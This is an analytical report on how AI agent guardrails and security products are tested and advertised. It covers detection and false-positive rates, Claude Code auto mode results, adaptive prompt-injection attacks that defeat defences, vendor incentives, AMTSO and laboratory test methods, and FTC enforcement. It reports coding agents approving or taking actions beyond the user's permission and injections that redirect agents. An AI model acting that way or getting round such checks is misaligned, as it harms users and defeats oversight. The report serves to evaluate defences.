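Even an accurate guardrail produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 10 are malicious, and its guardrail has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The guardrail catches about 10 malicious actions and flags about 1,000 harmless ones. An employee who checks every alarm will look at about 100 false ones for each attack, and will probably stop looking carefully.

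Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce false alarms to about 100, and 9% of alarms would then be real. A buyer of Falcon Guardian would therefore learn more from the false positive rate that CrowdStrike leaves out than from the 99% detection rate it advertises.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives March 2026 figures from real use. Auto mode, the safety check built into Claude Code, decides whether the coding agent's riskier actions can go ahead without asking the user. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions. With so few dangerous actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. At the measured rates, the company in the example would get about 400 false alarms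 and eight real ones.

The check uses a fast filter to flag anything doubtful and a slower model to reconsider what was flagged. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the employees' actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the slower model removed nearly all of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so the user may not notice. Liu assumed that a flagged tool output would stop the whole task, in which case ProtectAI v2, a widely used open guardrail, would have stopped 69% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker involved.

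### Attackers who try again

A fixed list usually reuses existing attacks. Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a prompt injection competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he points out that most of these prompts were designed to attack other AI models, so a guardrail that blocks them looks better than it is. An adaptive test gives a lower detection rate because it uses each failed attempt to improve the next, as a real attacker would. Liu used fixed attacks and therefore calls the measured rates upper bounds. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere used adaptive attacks to defeat most of the published defences they tested.

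Part of the difference between advertised and measured detection rates comes from repeated attempts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If each of 100 unrelated attempts had a 0.1% chance, at least one would succeed 9.5% of the time, so persistence alone could account for the rise. By the same arithmetic, a guardrail that misses 1% of attacks would let at least one of 100 through 63% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real attempts resemble one another. A company that noticed 50 failed attempts could also block the sender before the rest arrived.

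Guardrails can still help against an adaptive attacker. In Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker with 100 attempts at each browser task succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improved safeguards cut the success rate by more than four fifths, while the old ones barely changed it. A customer who knew only that the product had safeguards could not have told how effective they were.

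### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) supports the decision with a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each with auto mode on. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is still consistent with a small risk. If the attempts were independent and each had a probability *p* of success, the chance that all 720 would fail is (1 − *p*)^720. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/720, or 0.4%, so a higher success rate would be hard to reconcile with the result. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the upper bound on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

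The 720 runs were probably not all independent, since an attack that fails once against a model is likely to fail again. Counting only the 72 scenarios as independent gives an upper bound of 3/72, or about 4%. Neither bound applies to attacks outside the set.

These attacks also rarely worked on the tested models, because the attackers had optimised them against Opus 4.7, an older model. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, they succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the test could hardly show what auto mode added. The equivalent check in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cut the same attacks' success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version.

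Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks on Claude Code in auto mode that succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small sample of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, that auto mode relied on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

That is a fair description of any guardrail. Anthropic had also written in its August announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", but only near the end, long after the figure of zero. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a commentary on the episode, argues that the reply is more useful than the attack because most developers had been relying on auto mode for protection it does not guarantee.

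Other tests of auto mode give very different results:

| Test | What auto mode faced | Share it failed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | 720 injection attempts per model | 0% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Invented attacks added to coding sessions | 7% |
| Anthropic, with paid testers | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% |
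| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 dangerous actions from real sessions | 17% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | 24 actions outside the user's permission | 54% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the tests used different versions of auto mode and the zero also reflects the Claude models' own resistance to injection. But a vendor with these results could honestly advertise a rate anywhere from 83% to 100%. Anthropic published five of the six results, including the 17%, which it called "the honest number".

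Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, showed Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded against auto mode and kept a separate set secret. After Anthropic improved auto mode, Apollo tested it on the secret set. The new version caught about half of the secret attacks that auto mode had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Because Anthropic could not have tuned auto mode to the secret attacks, this is better evidence of a real improvement than rerunning the first set would have been.

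The 54% comes from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which studied mistakes by coding agents that were not under attack. The researchers gave agents tasks such as deleting old files and recorded whether the automatic check approved each step. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 19 of 52 that the user had permitted. The checks in Codex and in Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, approved 93% and 80% of the unauthorized actions.

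Many of the errors occurred because the requests did not say what was forbidden. For example, a user might ask for old files to be deleted without adding that colleagues' files were off limits. When the researchers added the missing rules and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its rate of wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. A company may therefore gain more from writing down what its agents are allowed to touch, which costs very little, than from buying a better guardrail.

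Simon Willison, a developer who writes about prompt injection, was impressed but not convinced by the August figures and asked for more independent confirmation. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but pointed out that 11% of dangerous commands still got past it.

### Red-teaming as a sales tool

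Schulhoff also argues that vendors use tests to sell guardrails. He describes an imagined sale, which he admits is "somewhat speculative". A company's head of security, worried about prompt injection, calls a vendor. The vendor runs an automated red-teaming program, which generates and refines attacks, and shows that the company's AI models can be made to misbehave. The vendor then offers a guardrail that it says will catch almost all such attacks.

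According to Schulhoff, automated red-teaming always finds something, because no current language model fully resists prompt injection. The vendor would find much the same thing for a careful customer as for a careless one, so its test, like Office Depot's scan, could not have come back clean. Schulhoff adds that the vendor's program would also break the vendor's own guardrail.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, says that more than 15,000 people try to break the latest models on its testing platform and "they haven't failed yet". Straiker's *Defend AI Runtime Security & Guardrails* offers to turn the findings of the company's red-teaming product into guardrail rules, then re-test the customer's application to verify that "the risk is closed". If the re-test uses the same attacks, passing it shows only that the guardrail blocks those attacks.

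Office Depot's malware findings were often false, whereas a successful attack on an AI model is real, and its value depends on what it achieves. A company learns little from an attack that makes a chatbot with no tools say something rude, but if an attack makes an invoice agent pay the wrong account, the company can remove the permission that allowed it. Schulhoff accepts this and recommends testing the points where AI models connect to other software.

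He is less convincing when he argues that nobody can measure a guardrail because there are too many possible prompts to test, a number he writes as one followed by a million zeroes. A random sample can describe a very large population, as it does in polling. Guardrails are hard to measure because attackers do not choose prompts at random, so a random sample does not represent the prompts they use. His conclusion that guardrails "don't work" also goes too far, since Anthropic's improved safeguards cut an adaptive attacker's success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%.

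Schulhoff would also gain commercially if companies spent their guardrail budgets on expertise. His company sells courses and a certification in AI red-teaming, private red-teaming and security advice. In the same essay, he tells companies to hire an expert or retrain their security staff, and recommends his own course.

### Subscriptions and settings

The main alternative to detecting attacks is to limit what an agent can do, often called containment. flyingpenguin's *Unstoppable AI as the Business Model*, a post on a security blog, argues that vendors neglect containment for commercial reasons. A classifier that looks for malicious prompts is sold as a subscription, while a rule that a dangerous action needs approval is a setting that the customer "writes once and never pays for again". Vendors therefore have reason to present detection as the main problem and permissions as a detail. The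 post promotes no product.

Selling a guardrail could bring in much more revenue than restricting an agent's permissions. For example, a guardrail that costs $50,000 a year would bring in $250,000 over five years, part of which could pay for salespeople and advertising. An engineer might restrict the same agent's permissions in two weeks for $10,000, which is too little for anyone to advertise the work, even if it protects the company better.

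Vendors also sell containment. Tool gateways, skill scanners and products that manage agents' permissions make up almost a third of the Agent Security Index. Anthropic describes running an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. It also reports that its own containment has sometimes failed, usually in parts it had built itself rather than in well-established software.

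Approval rules have the same weakness as Sage's questions to the user, because people approve requests out of habit. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment, where a mistake would do them no harm, so developers may be more careful with their own projects, although Anthropic's customers approve 97% of the requests they see.

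A sandbox reduces this problem by making most approval requests unnecessary. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, approval requests fell by 84%. Like Norton's Safe Zone, a sandbox is also easy to test, and a customer can repeat the test after every update.

Unlike a guardrail vendor, Anthropic earns nothing directly from detection on most Claude Code subscriptions, because it stopped charging those subscribers for the computing that auto mode uses. But it sells the agent, and it says that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It therefore benefits when customers trust auto mode enough to leave the agent working alone.

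### Layered defence

Many vendors no longer claim that a guardrail is enough on its own. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that applies guardrails to AI traffic, says no defence is complete, "only layered". Zuplo, another gateway vendor, describes AI firewalls as one layer of defence and warns that a patient attacker will eventually get past a firewall that blocks 95% of attacks. Darktrace, a security company, warns that monitoring prompts alone can create a false sense of security. Anthropic also says that protection built around the AI model "will never be 100% effective".

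This is good engineering advice, and each company also sells some of the layers. Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* (2026) criticises vendors who frighten customers and then offer a cure, and warns against tests that use generic lists of attacks. It ends by recommending the company's own testing platform, attack program and defences.

An extra layer helps only if it catches attacks the others miss. If two guardrails each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% do. Liu's results suggest that this overlap is common. Only PIGuard, which had trained on similar examples, reliably caught injections that asked the agent to do an unrelated but harmless-looking task. The next best guardrail caught 39%, and each of the others caught at most 20%. Limiting the agent's permissions is a more useful second layer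 because it does not depend on recognising the injected text.

Layers also make it harder to hold a vendor responsible. When an attack succeeds, the guardrail's vendor can say that the permissions were too broad, the gateway's vendor can say that the guardrail should have caught it, and both may be right. A customer can find out what one layer contributes by running the same adaptive attacks with and without it, as Anthropic did in its browser test.

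## The first independent tests of agent security products

In 2026 several outside organizations tried to improve on vendors' own detection rates. AMTSO, the testing standards body, wrote rules for testing agent security products. Many of these rules would make scores harder to inflate. SecureIQLab and NSS Labs, two laboratories in Austin, Texas, announced tests of guardrails, and the security company Adversa AI rated more than 100 agents. But neither laboratory appears to have published a comparison of guardrails by early December, and the only guardrail score from either one is on the website of the company that sells the product.

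### What AMTSO wants testers to do

AMTSO's newest working group wrote its guidelines for testing agent security products "at speed", as AMTSO (2026) put it when releasing a draft in June. The public could comment until 20 July, and AMTSO adopted the guidelines on 2 September, according to its *Documents*. The draft of *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) covers any product that claims to protect agents, whether it filters text, checks actions or comes with the agent platform. The adopted text may differ, since AMTSO allowed for changes after the comments.

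Two of the draft's rules deal with attacks that would have failed anyway. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompt injections to an agent behind a guardrail, and 95 fail. The vendor could advertise 95%. The tester then switches the guardrail off, and 80 of the injections still fail because the AI model ignores them. The guardrail stopped 15 of the 20 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, or 75%.

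Under the draft, a tester reports the model's own refusals but does not credit them to the product. An attack normally counts only if it can do its harm with the product switched off, so a vendor can't pad its score with old prompts that no longer work. This rule also protects vendors, because a tester can't mark a product down for letting through a harmless instruction.

These rules get more expensive to follow as models improve. In the August test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks succeeded about 0.09% of the time with the safeguards off. At that rate, a tester would need about 110,000 attempts to see 100 successes. Many testers will probably use an older or weaker model instead, and a guardrail's score with that model may not apply to the one a customer uses. AMTSO wants testers to publish the model's name and version, which at least lets readers see when it differs from their own.

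### Credit for asking the user

A product earns full credit for stopping the harm at any stage, so blocking the email that would carry stolen data counts as much as spotting the hidden instruction to send it. Testers should rely on what they can observe, such as whether the data reached a server they control, rather than on the vendor's word. An alert that arrives after the data has gone counts as detection but not prevention.

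But the draft also counts a request for the user's approval as prevention, which can inflate a product's score. A product that blocks 60 of 100 attacks and asks the user about another 35 would have a prevention rate of 95%. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. If customers did no better, they would refuse about five of the 35, and the product would stop about 65 attacks. AMTSO tells testers to separate automatic blocks from approvals and to describe whether the request gives the user enough information to decide. A careful reader of the full report would therefore see the problem, but a customer who saw only "95%" in an advertisement would not.

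Gen Digital would benefit from this rule, because its Sage software asks the user about doubtful actions. Four of the draft's 14 named contributors work for Gen or its brand Avira, more than for any other organisation. One of them, Avira's Alexander Vukcevic, sits on AMTSO's board. Two others work for the vendors F-Secure and OPSWAT, seven work for five testing companies, and one is an individual member. Testing companies are better represented than in the group behind AMTSO's 2018 testing standard, where vendors outnumbered them ten to four. AMTSO's president, Stefan Dumitrascu, contributed as a member of Artifact Security, a testing company.

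There is no evidence that Gen's staff shaped the approval rule to suit Sage, and approval requests do stop some attacks. But none of the named contributors came from companies that sell guardrails to businesses, such as Check Point, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, so Gen had more say than its likely competitors.

### False alarms, reruns and borrowed attacks

Testers should also run harmless tasks that look risky, such as an authorised bulk export of data or a developer's search for exposed passwords, because a product can score well against attacks by blocking too much. They should report false positives separately from the attack score, since a combined score could hide them.

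Testers also need to repeat attacks, because an AI model can respond differently to the same text. If an attack gets past a guardrail three times in ten, the guardrail has a 70% chance of stopping it in a single run, and a tester who wanted a good result could rerun a bad one. The guardrail would stop it in all of ten runs only about 3% of the time. Under the draft, testers repeat an attack where this randomness matters and publish the spread of outcomes. AMTSO leaves the number of repetitions to the tester, so a laboratory could still run an attack only twice.

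Vendors sometimes supply the attacks used in a test, and a vendor will tend to supply attacks that its product already catches. Suppose a vendor provides 40 of the 200 attacks in a test. If its product stops all 40 and 60% of the rest, it scores 68%. Testers should disclose where their attacks came from and avoid relying too heavily on one vendor. The draft does not require a separate score for each source, which would show the 60%.

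### What the draft leaves open

The most serious omission from AMTSO's rules is a requirement for adaptive tests, in which the attacker adjusts to the product's defenses. The rules cover attacks that unfold over several messages, but a laboratory could follow every rule while using only a fixed list of attacks.

Testers must record the product's settings, but the draft doesn't require those settings to match what customers use. Under this rule, readers would have discovered Qihoo 360's special configuration only by comparing it with the public version. The draft also matches each test to the vendor's claims. This is fair to a product that protects only browser agents, but it lets a vendor avoid a hard test by claiming less. Scenarios may count equally in this first version, so a leaked calendar entry could weigh as much as a fraudulent payment.

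The draft guidelines do not cover who pays for a test or whether a vendor can keep a bad result private, though AMTSO's separate testing standard requires laboratories to disclose their funding. The guidelines are only advice, with "should" in nearly every rule, and a laboratory that ignores them can still publish its scores.

### SecureIQLab's 32 scenarios

SecureIQLab wrote its plan three months before AMTSO released the draft. *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 18 products that SecureIQLab considered testing, including Check Point's Lakera, SentinelOne's Prompt Security and Google's Model Armor, but none from Microsoft, Amazon or CrowdStrike. SecureIQLab pays for the test itself, can buy a product if the vendor does not volunteer, and uses the settings the vendor recommends to all customers. This makes it harder for vendors to submit a special version than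 in a test that relies on copies they supply. SecureIQLab later sells vendors the right to use the results in marketing, which gives it some interest in good scores.

The test has 24 attack scenarios and eight harmless ones that resemble attacks. One of the harmless scenarios uses a 16-digit number that is not a payment card number, to see whether the product treats it as one. Vendors could read about this scenario in the public plan about eight weeks before testing was due to start. A vendor that fixed the mistake beforehand would help its customers, but its score would be a weaker guide to its other mistakes. The plan does not contain the attacks themselves, though SecureIQLab invites readers to ask for details.

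SecureIQLab's plan gives a product 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without logging it, and 25% for only logging it. It groups false positives with attacks under "security efficacy". If all 32 scenarios had equal weight, a product that blocked and logged everything, including legitimate activity, would score 75%. SecureIQLab intends to weight scenarios by risk, but the plan does not give the weights. It also has no rule for attacks that the AI model refuses on its own.

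SecureIQLab's test has little to do with agents. It excluded standalone firewalls for agents and for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. Only one scenario is mainly about an AI system misusing its tools, while others cover problems such as toxic content and invented academic citations. A company choosing protection for an invoice agent would learn something about how well a product filters documents, but little about whether the product would stop a bad payment.

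SecureIQLab handles failures better than certifiers that name only the products that passed. Vendors see their results before publication and have two weeks to dispute them. They can still ask to withdraw after seeing their scores, until the disputes end. SecureIQLab accepts only three reasons: the product is outside the test's scope, it is not yet on general sale, or publication would not serve the public interest. The third reason is vague enough to abuse. But SecureIQLab lists a product withdrawn after testing as "Tested, not published", so buyers know that a result exists.

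AMTSO's calendar entry for the test, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), lists a publication date of 20 July 2026, but no results were public by early December. SecureIQLab had reserved the right to move its dates so that vendors could take part or fix flaws. It does not generally hide bad scores. In March, SecureIQLab (2026) published a comparison of 12 cloud firewalls with security scores from 36.3% to 98.5%.

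### F5's 97%

F5, which sells the former CalypsoAI product, has already published SecureIQLab figures for its guardrail. According to F5, its web application firewall alone protected against 19% of attacks on AI applications, and adding F5 AI Guardrails raised this to 97%. The combination stopped 95% of prompt injections and every attack in which an AI model's output carried something harmful, such as malicious code, to another program.

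The firewall alone stopped 19% of the attacks, and adding the guardrail raised that to 97%, so the guardrail stopped roughly 96% of what the firewall missed. But F5 doesn't report what happened with both products off, so the AI model may have resisted some of those attacks on its own. F5 gives a false positive score for the firewall, 93.4% "avoidance", but none for the guardrail. It asks for the reader's details before providing the full report, and it doesn't disclose on the page who paid for the test. The 95% rate against prompt injection is well below the 99% that CrowdStrike advertises, although the two figures come from different attacks.

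### NSS Labs returns

NSS Labs began its guardrail programme in March 2026 and published a method in April. NSS Labs (2026) plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations in eight areas, including agents' use of tools. This is far more ambitious than SecureIQLab's 32 scenarios and covers agents more directly. The programme's lead partner, Keysight Technologies, helps develop and run the tests. Keysight's role is to build test environments, so it has less reason than a guardrail vendor to want good scores.

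NSS Labs, which once went to court partly over giving vendors advance notice, does not show vendors all the test cases beforehand, but it let them comment on the method until 15 May. It does not aim to name a winner, and it matches the tests to each product's documented features. Two products that both score 95% may therefore have faced different tests, and a buyer who compares the scores directly could choose the weaker one.

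NSS Labs was closer to some vendors than others. It wrote two papers on AI security with Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails. One of the papers gives buyers questions to ask vendors. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) describes a paper NSS Labs published with the same companies' support, which argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic guardrail tests. The argument may well be right, but it also helps to sell guardrails, and the three companies would be natural candidates for the test.

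By late July, the NSS Labs website listed the guardrail method but no results. The laboratory's release on another product, *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026), shows what readers might get. It reports that Zscaler's web security service wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 harmless samples. It also gives a block rate of 99.05% for attacks that exploit software flaws, but its counts, 311 blocked out of 317, work out to 98.1%. NSS Labs does not explain the difference, which readers can see only because the laboratory published the counts.

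NSS Labs has published poor results for vendors' products since it reopened. In 2025 it reported ways to get around several companies' firewalls. Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet acknowledged the findings, updated their software within a couple of weeks and booked new tests, according to NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products*.

### Ratings that test something else

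Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) ranks more than 100 agents, and the company calls it the largest independent assessment of its kind. Its method is open source, with contributors and reviewers from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports that 11% of agents in production passed and that 98% of the agents scored had all three parts of the "lethal trifecta".

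Adversa sells AI security, so it gains when agents do badly. Agents can still get good ratings from it, and anyone can check the trifecta finding by looking at what an agent can read and do. But that finding shows only that an attack is possible. Adversa also rates agents rather than the products that protect them, so its ranking can't help a company choose a guardrail.

The Agent Security Index lists guardrails and does not let vendors write their own rankings, but it has no laboratory results to rank the guardrails by.

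| Tester | Who pays | What vendors see beforehand | Failures | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureIQLab | Itself; vendors later buy marketing rights | Scenarios, but not the attacks in the public plan | Published, unless it accepts a withdrawal, which it lists | None from the comparison; F5 advertises 97% |
| NSS Labs | Not announced; Keysight is lead partner | The method, but not every test case | Not announced for this test; it has published weak firewall results | None by late July |
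| Adversa AI | Adversa led the work and sells AI security | The open method | 89% of agents in production did not pass | June 2026, for agents only |
| Agent Security Index | Not announced; vendors can't buy a ranking | No laboratory test yet | No laboratory test yet | Pending on 20 November |

### Rules that came early and products that change

Testing rules arrived much sooner for agent security than for antivirus. AMTSO published its first antivirus testing guidance in 2008, 16 years after the Michelangelo scare, and its guidelines on false positives in 2010. It published both kinds of guidance for agent security within about three years of the market's start. Vendors have not yet had time to build their advertising around a bad test, as they might have if an early laboratory test with a fixed list of attacks and no harmless tasks had become the model.

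Two days after the adoption, AMTSO (2026) listed 16 other tests under way or recently finished. None covered agent security, but it was too soon for that to mean much. AMTSO had adopted guidelines for testing protection against scams in late May, and the first tests based on them were about to appear in September. On the same schedule, the first agent tests that follow the new rules would appear around the end of 2026.

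The test results could go out of date quickly. SecureIQLab planned about 20 weeks between its method and its report. Two of its candidates announced product changes that autumn: Lasso Security a new guardrail engine in September, and Fortinet a cloud version of its guardrails in October. Even if SecureIQLab had published on time, a buyer in November would have been reading about older versions of both. LLM Guard, an open-source guardrail, lost its maintainers in July. The AI models also change, and AMTSO warns that results may not carry over from one release to the next.

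Antivirus laboratories test every month or two, so one outdated result does little harm. A guardrail laboratory would have to rerun its attacks several times with each product switched on and several times with it off whenever an important model came out. Vendors would probably have to pay for much of this, as they do for antivirus tests.

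## Regulators, liability and insurance for security claims that fail

American advertising law requires a company to have evidence for a claim before making it, so a vendor can get into legal trouble over an advertised score even if no laboratory ever checks it. Under a policy statement the FTC issued in the 1980s, an objective claim, such as that a product stops 99% of attacks, implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. A seller without one breaks the law even if later tests show that the claim was true, although the FTC may then decide not to sue.

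How much evidence the seller needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A seller that says what evidence it has, as in "tests prove", must have at least that evidence. CrowdStrike attributes the 99% detection rate of Falcon Guardian to "internal benchmark testing", so it must have tests that support the figure. It doesn't have to publish them or show them to customers who ask, but the FTC can demand to see them.

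### A weapons scanner and a text detector

In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv Technologies over inflated detection claims and settled at the same time. Evolv's walk-through scanners looked for weapons in more than 800 American schools. The company had advertised that they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the FTC, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used it to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of all harmless visitors, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to search about 500 of them every morning. Guardrail vendors face the same trade-off between missed threats and false alarms when they set a threshold.

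Evolv also promoted a test report as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party". The complaint alleges that Evolv helped the testers design the experiment, worked with them to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at their conferences (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Evolv's customers were school systems with purchasing departments, and the report was the sort of evidence a careful buyer would ask for.

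Evolv paid no money under the order. The order bars it from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, false alarm rates or test results, and required it to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Because Evolv's contracts generally ran for several years, cancellations could have cost it more than a modest fine, but only if many schools canceled.

The second case concerned Workado, which sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI model had written a text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the tool's model had learned to classify only academic writing, but customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On non-academic text written by AI, the tool was right about 53% of the time. PIGuard, the guardrail that did well on emails similar to its training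 data and badly on other agent data, had the same problem.

The FTC said the product "did no better than a coin toss", which may be too harsh. If 53% is the share of AI-written texts the tool caught, its accuracy also depends on how often it wrongly flagged human writing. A tool that catches 53% of AI texts and flags 5% of human ones would be far better than a coin toss, though well short of 98% accurate.

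Workado also avoided a monetary penalty, as the law firm Benesch notes. The FTC's final order forbids it from making claims about how effective its detectors are without competent and reliable evidence. The proposed terms also required Workado to describe its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. That rule would be useful for guardrail vendors too, since CrowdStrike's footnote gives the kind of test but not the number of attacks.

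### No case yet against an agent security vendor

The FTC does not appear to have sued any vendor of agent security products by early December 2026. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, reviews US action against misleading AI claims up to August and mentions no such case. The lack of a suit proves little about the vendors, because the market is young and the FTC rarely announces an investigation of this kind before finishing it.

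Selling to businesses would not protect a guardrail vendor from FTC enforcement. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen FTC cases over exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and May 2026, and seven of the last eight concerned marketing to other businesses.

The thirteenth was against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms. They sold small businesses an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to pick up relevant conversations from smart devices and target advertisements. The FTC alleged that no such tool existed and that the companies instead resold email lists at a large markup. They agreed to pay a total of $930,000 under orders the FTC (2026) finalized in August. The agency also charged the smaller firms with giving Cox the misleading sales material. A guardrail vendor that gives its resellers exaggerated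 figures could face the same charge.

Two other cases come close to agent security. Air AI sold entrepreneurs and small businesses an AI product that it claimed could replace human staff. The FTC's suit against the company may have been the first consumer protection case over the marketing of AI agents, according to DLA Piper (2025). In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted the activities of Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sextortion, or blackmail over intimate images. The FTC (2026) alleges that the company misled victims into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. Its business resembles fake antivirus more than a guardrail, because its customers were frightened individuals.

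### Penalties and gains

A company that considers only money will break a rule when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a vendor can earn $20 million from a false claim, has a one in four chance of being caught, and would then pay $15 million. The expected penalty is $3.75 million, so the false claim is profitable. The penalty would have to be $80 million to remove the profit. Better detection alone would not be enough, because with a $15 million penalty the vendor would still gain $5 million even if the regulator always caught it.

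The antivirus penalties were mostly small compared with the revenue, where anyone knows the revenue:

| Case | Years of conduct | Order | Amount | Revenue from the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee and Symantec, automatic renewals in New York | Until 2009 | 2009 | $750,000 in total | Not known |
| Innovative Marketing, fake antivirus | Until 2008 | 2012 | Over $163 million, against one defendant | At least $40 million, from a million buyers |
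| Office Depot and Support.com, false malware findings | 2009 to 2016 | 2019 | $35 million | About $81 million, if each person refunded had bought one $150 repair |
| Avast, sale of browsing data, US | 2014 to 2020 | 2024 | $16.5 million | "Tens of millions" of dollars |
| Avast, Czech fine | Two months of 2019 proved | 2024 | About €14 million, returned during appeals | Not known for those two months |

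Revenue overstates the gain, because Jumpshot had to pay staff and Office Depot's technicians did some work for the money. Avast also lost the Jumpshot business, damaged its reputation and faced claims in several countries, so it may well have ended up worse off. But an executive deciding in 2014 whether to sell the data would also have discounted a penalty ten years away. At 8% a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth 46 cents today.

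Penalties have since become harder to impose. The FTC used to obtain money by asking a federal court for an injunction, and Office Depot settled while this was still possible. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that these injunctions can only stop present or future violations. Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, agreed with the ruling in his 2024 statement on Evolv. According to DLA Piper, to get money in a case like Cox's, the FTC would have had to win an order in its own administrative proceeding and then sue in federal court. A defendant that knows this can hold out for a smaller settlement.

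The operators of Air AI will pay $50,000, although the FTC alleged that customers lost roughly $19 million, according to CFO Dive. That is about 26 cents for every $100 of alleged losses. Settlements this small often mean that the defendants have little money left, in which case a larger fine would not have helped their customers.

Repeat offenders face heavier penalties. Once an FTC order like the one Workado accepted is final, each violation can cost up to $53,088, so a thousand violations could cost $53 million. This gives Workado a strong reason to be careful with its next claim, but it doesn't deter a vendor that has never been under an order.

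### Liability caps and the CrowdStrike outage

Customers who suffer losses can sue the vendor themselves, but a typical software licence caps the vendor's liability at an amount linked to the fees the customer has paid. The cap makes some sense, because a vendor that charges $60 a year for each computer can't insure every customer against every loss, and the customer knows better than the vendor what an hour of downtime would cost. But the cap also means that the vendor bears only a small part of the harm when it cuts corners.

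On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty Falcon update that crashed more than eight million Windows machines. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million in fuel savings. It sued CrowdStrike three months after the outage. CrowdStrike's lawyer expected the judge to reject Delta's case or limit damages to "single-digit millions of dollars", according to Stempel (2025), in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. Damages of $9 million would cover less than 2% of Delta's $500 million net loss.

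A liability cap generally does not protect a company that was grossly negligent, so much of what Delta could recover depends on whether it can prove gross negligence. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed that claim to proceed, noting Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. She also allowed a claim of computer trespass and part of a fraud claim. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* instead emphasised the claims she dismissed and the likelihood that the cap would apply. In March 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to the *Commitments and Contingencies* note in CrowdStrike's annual report.

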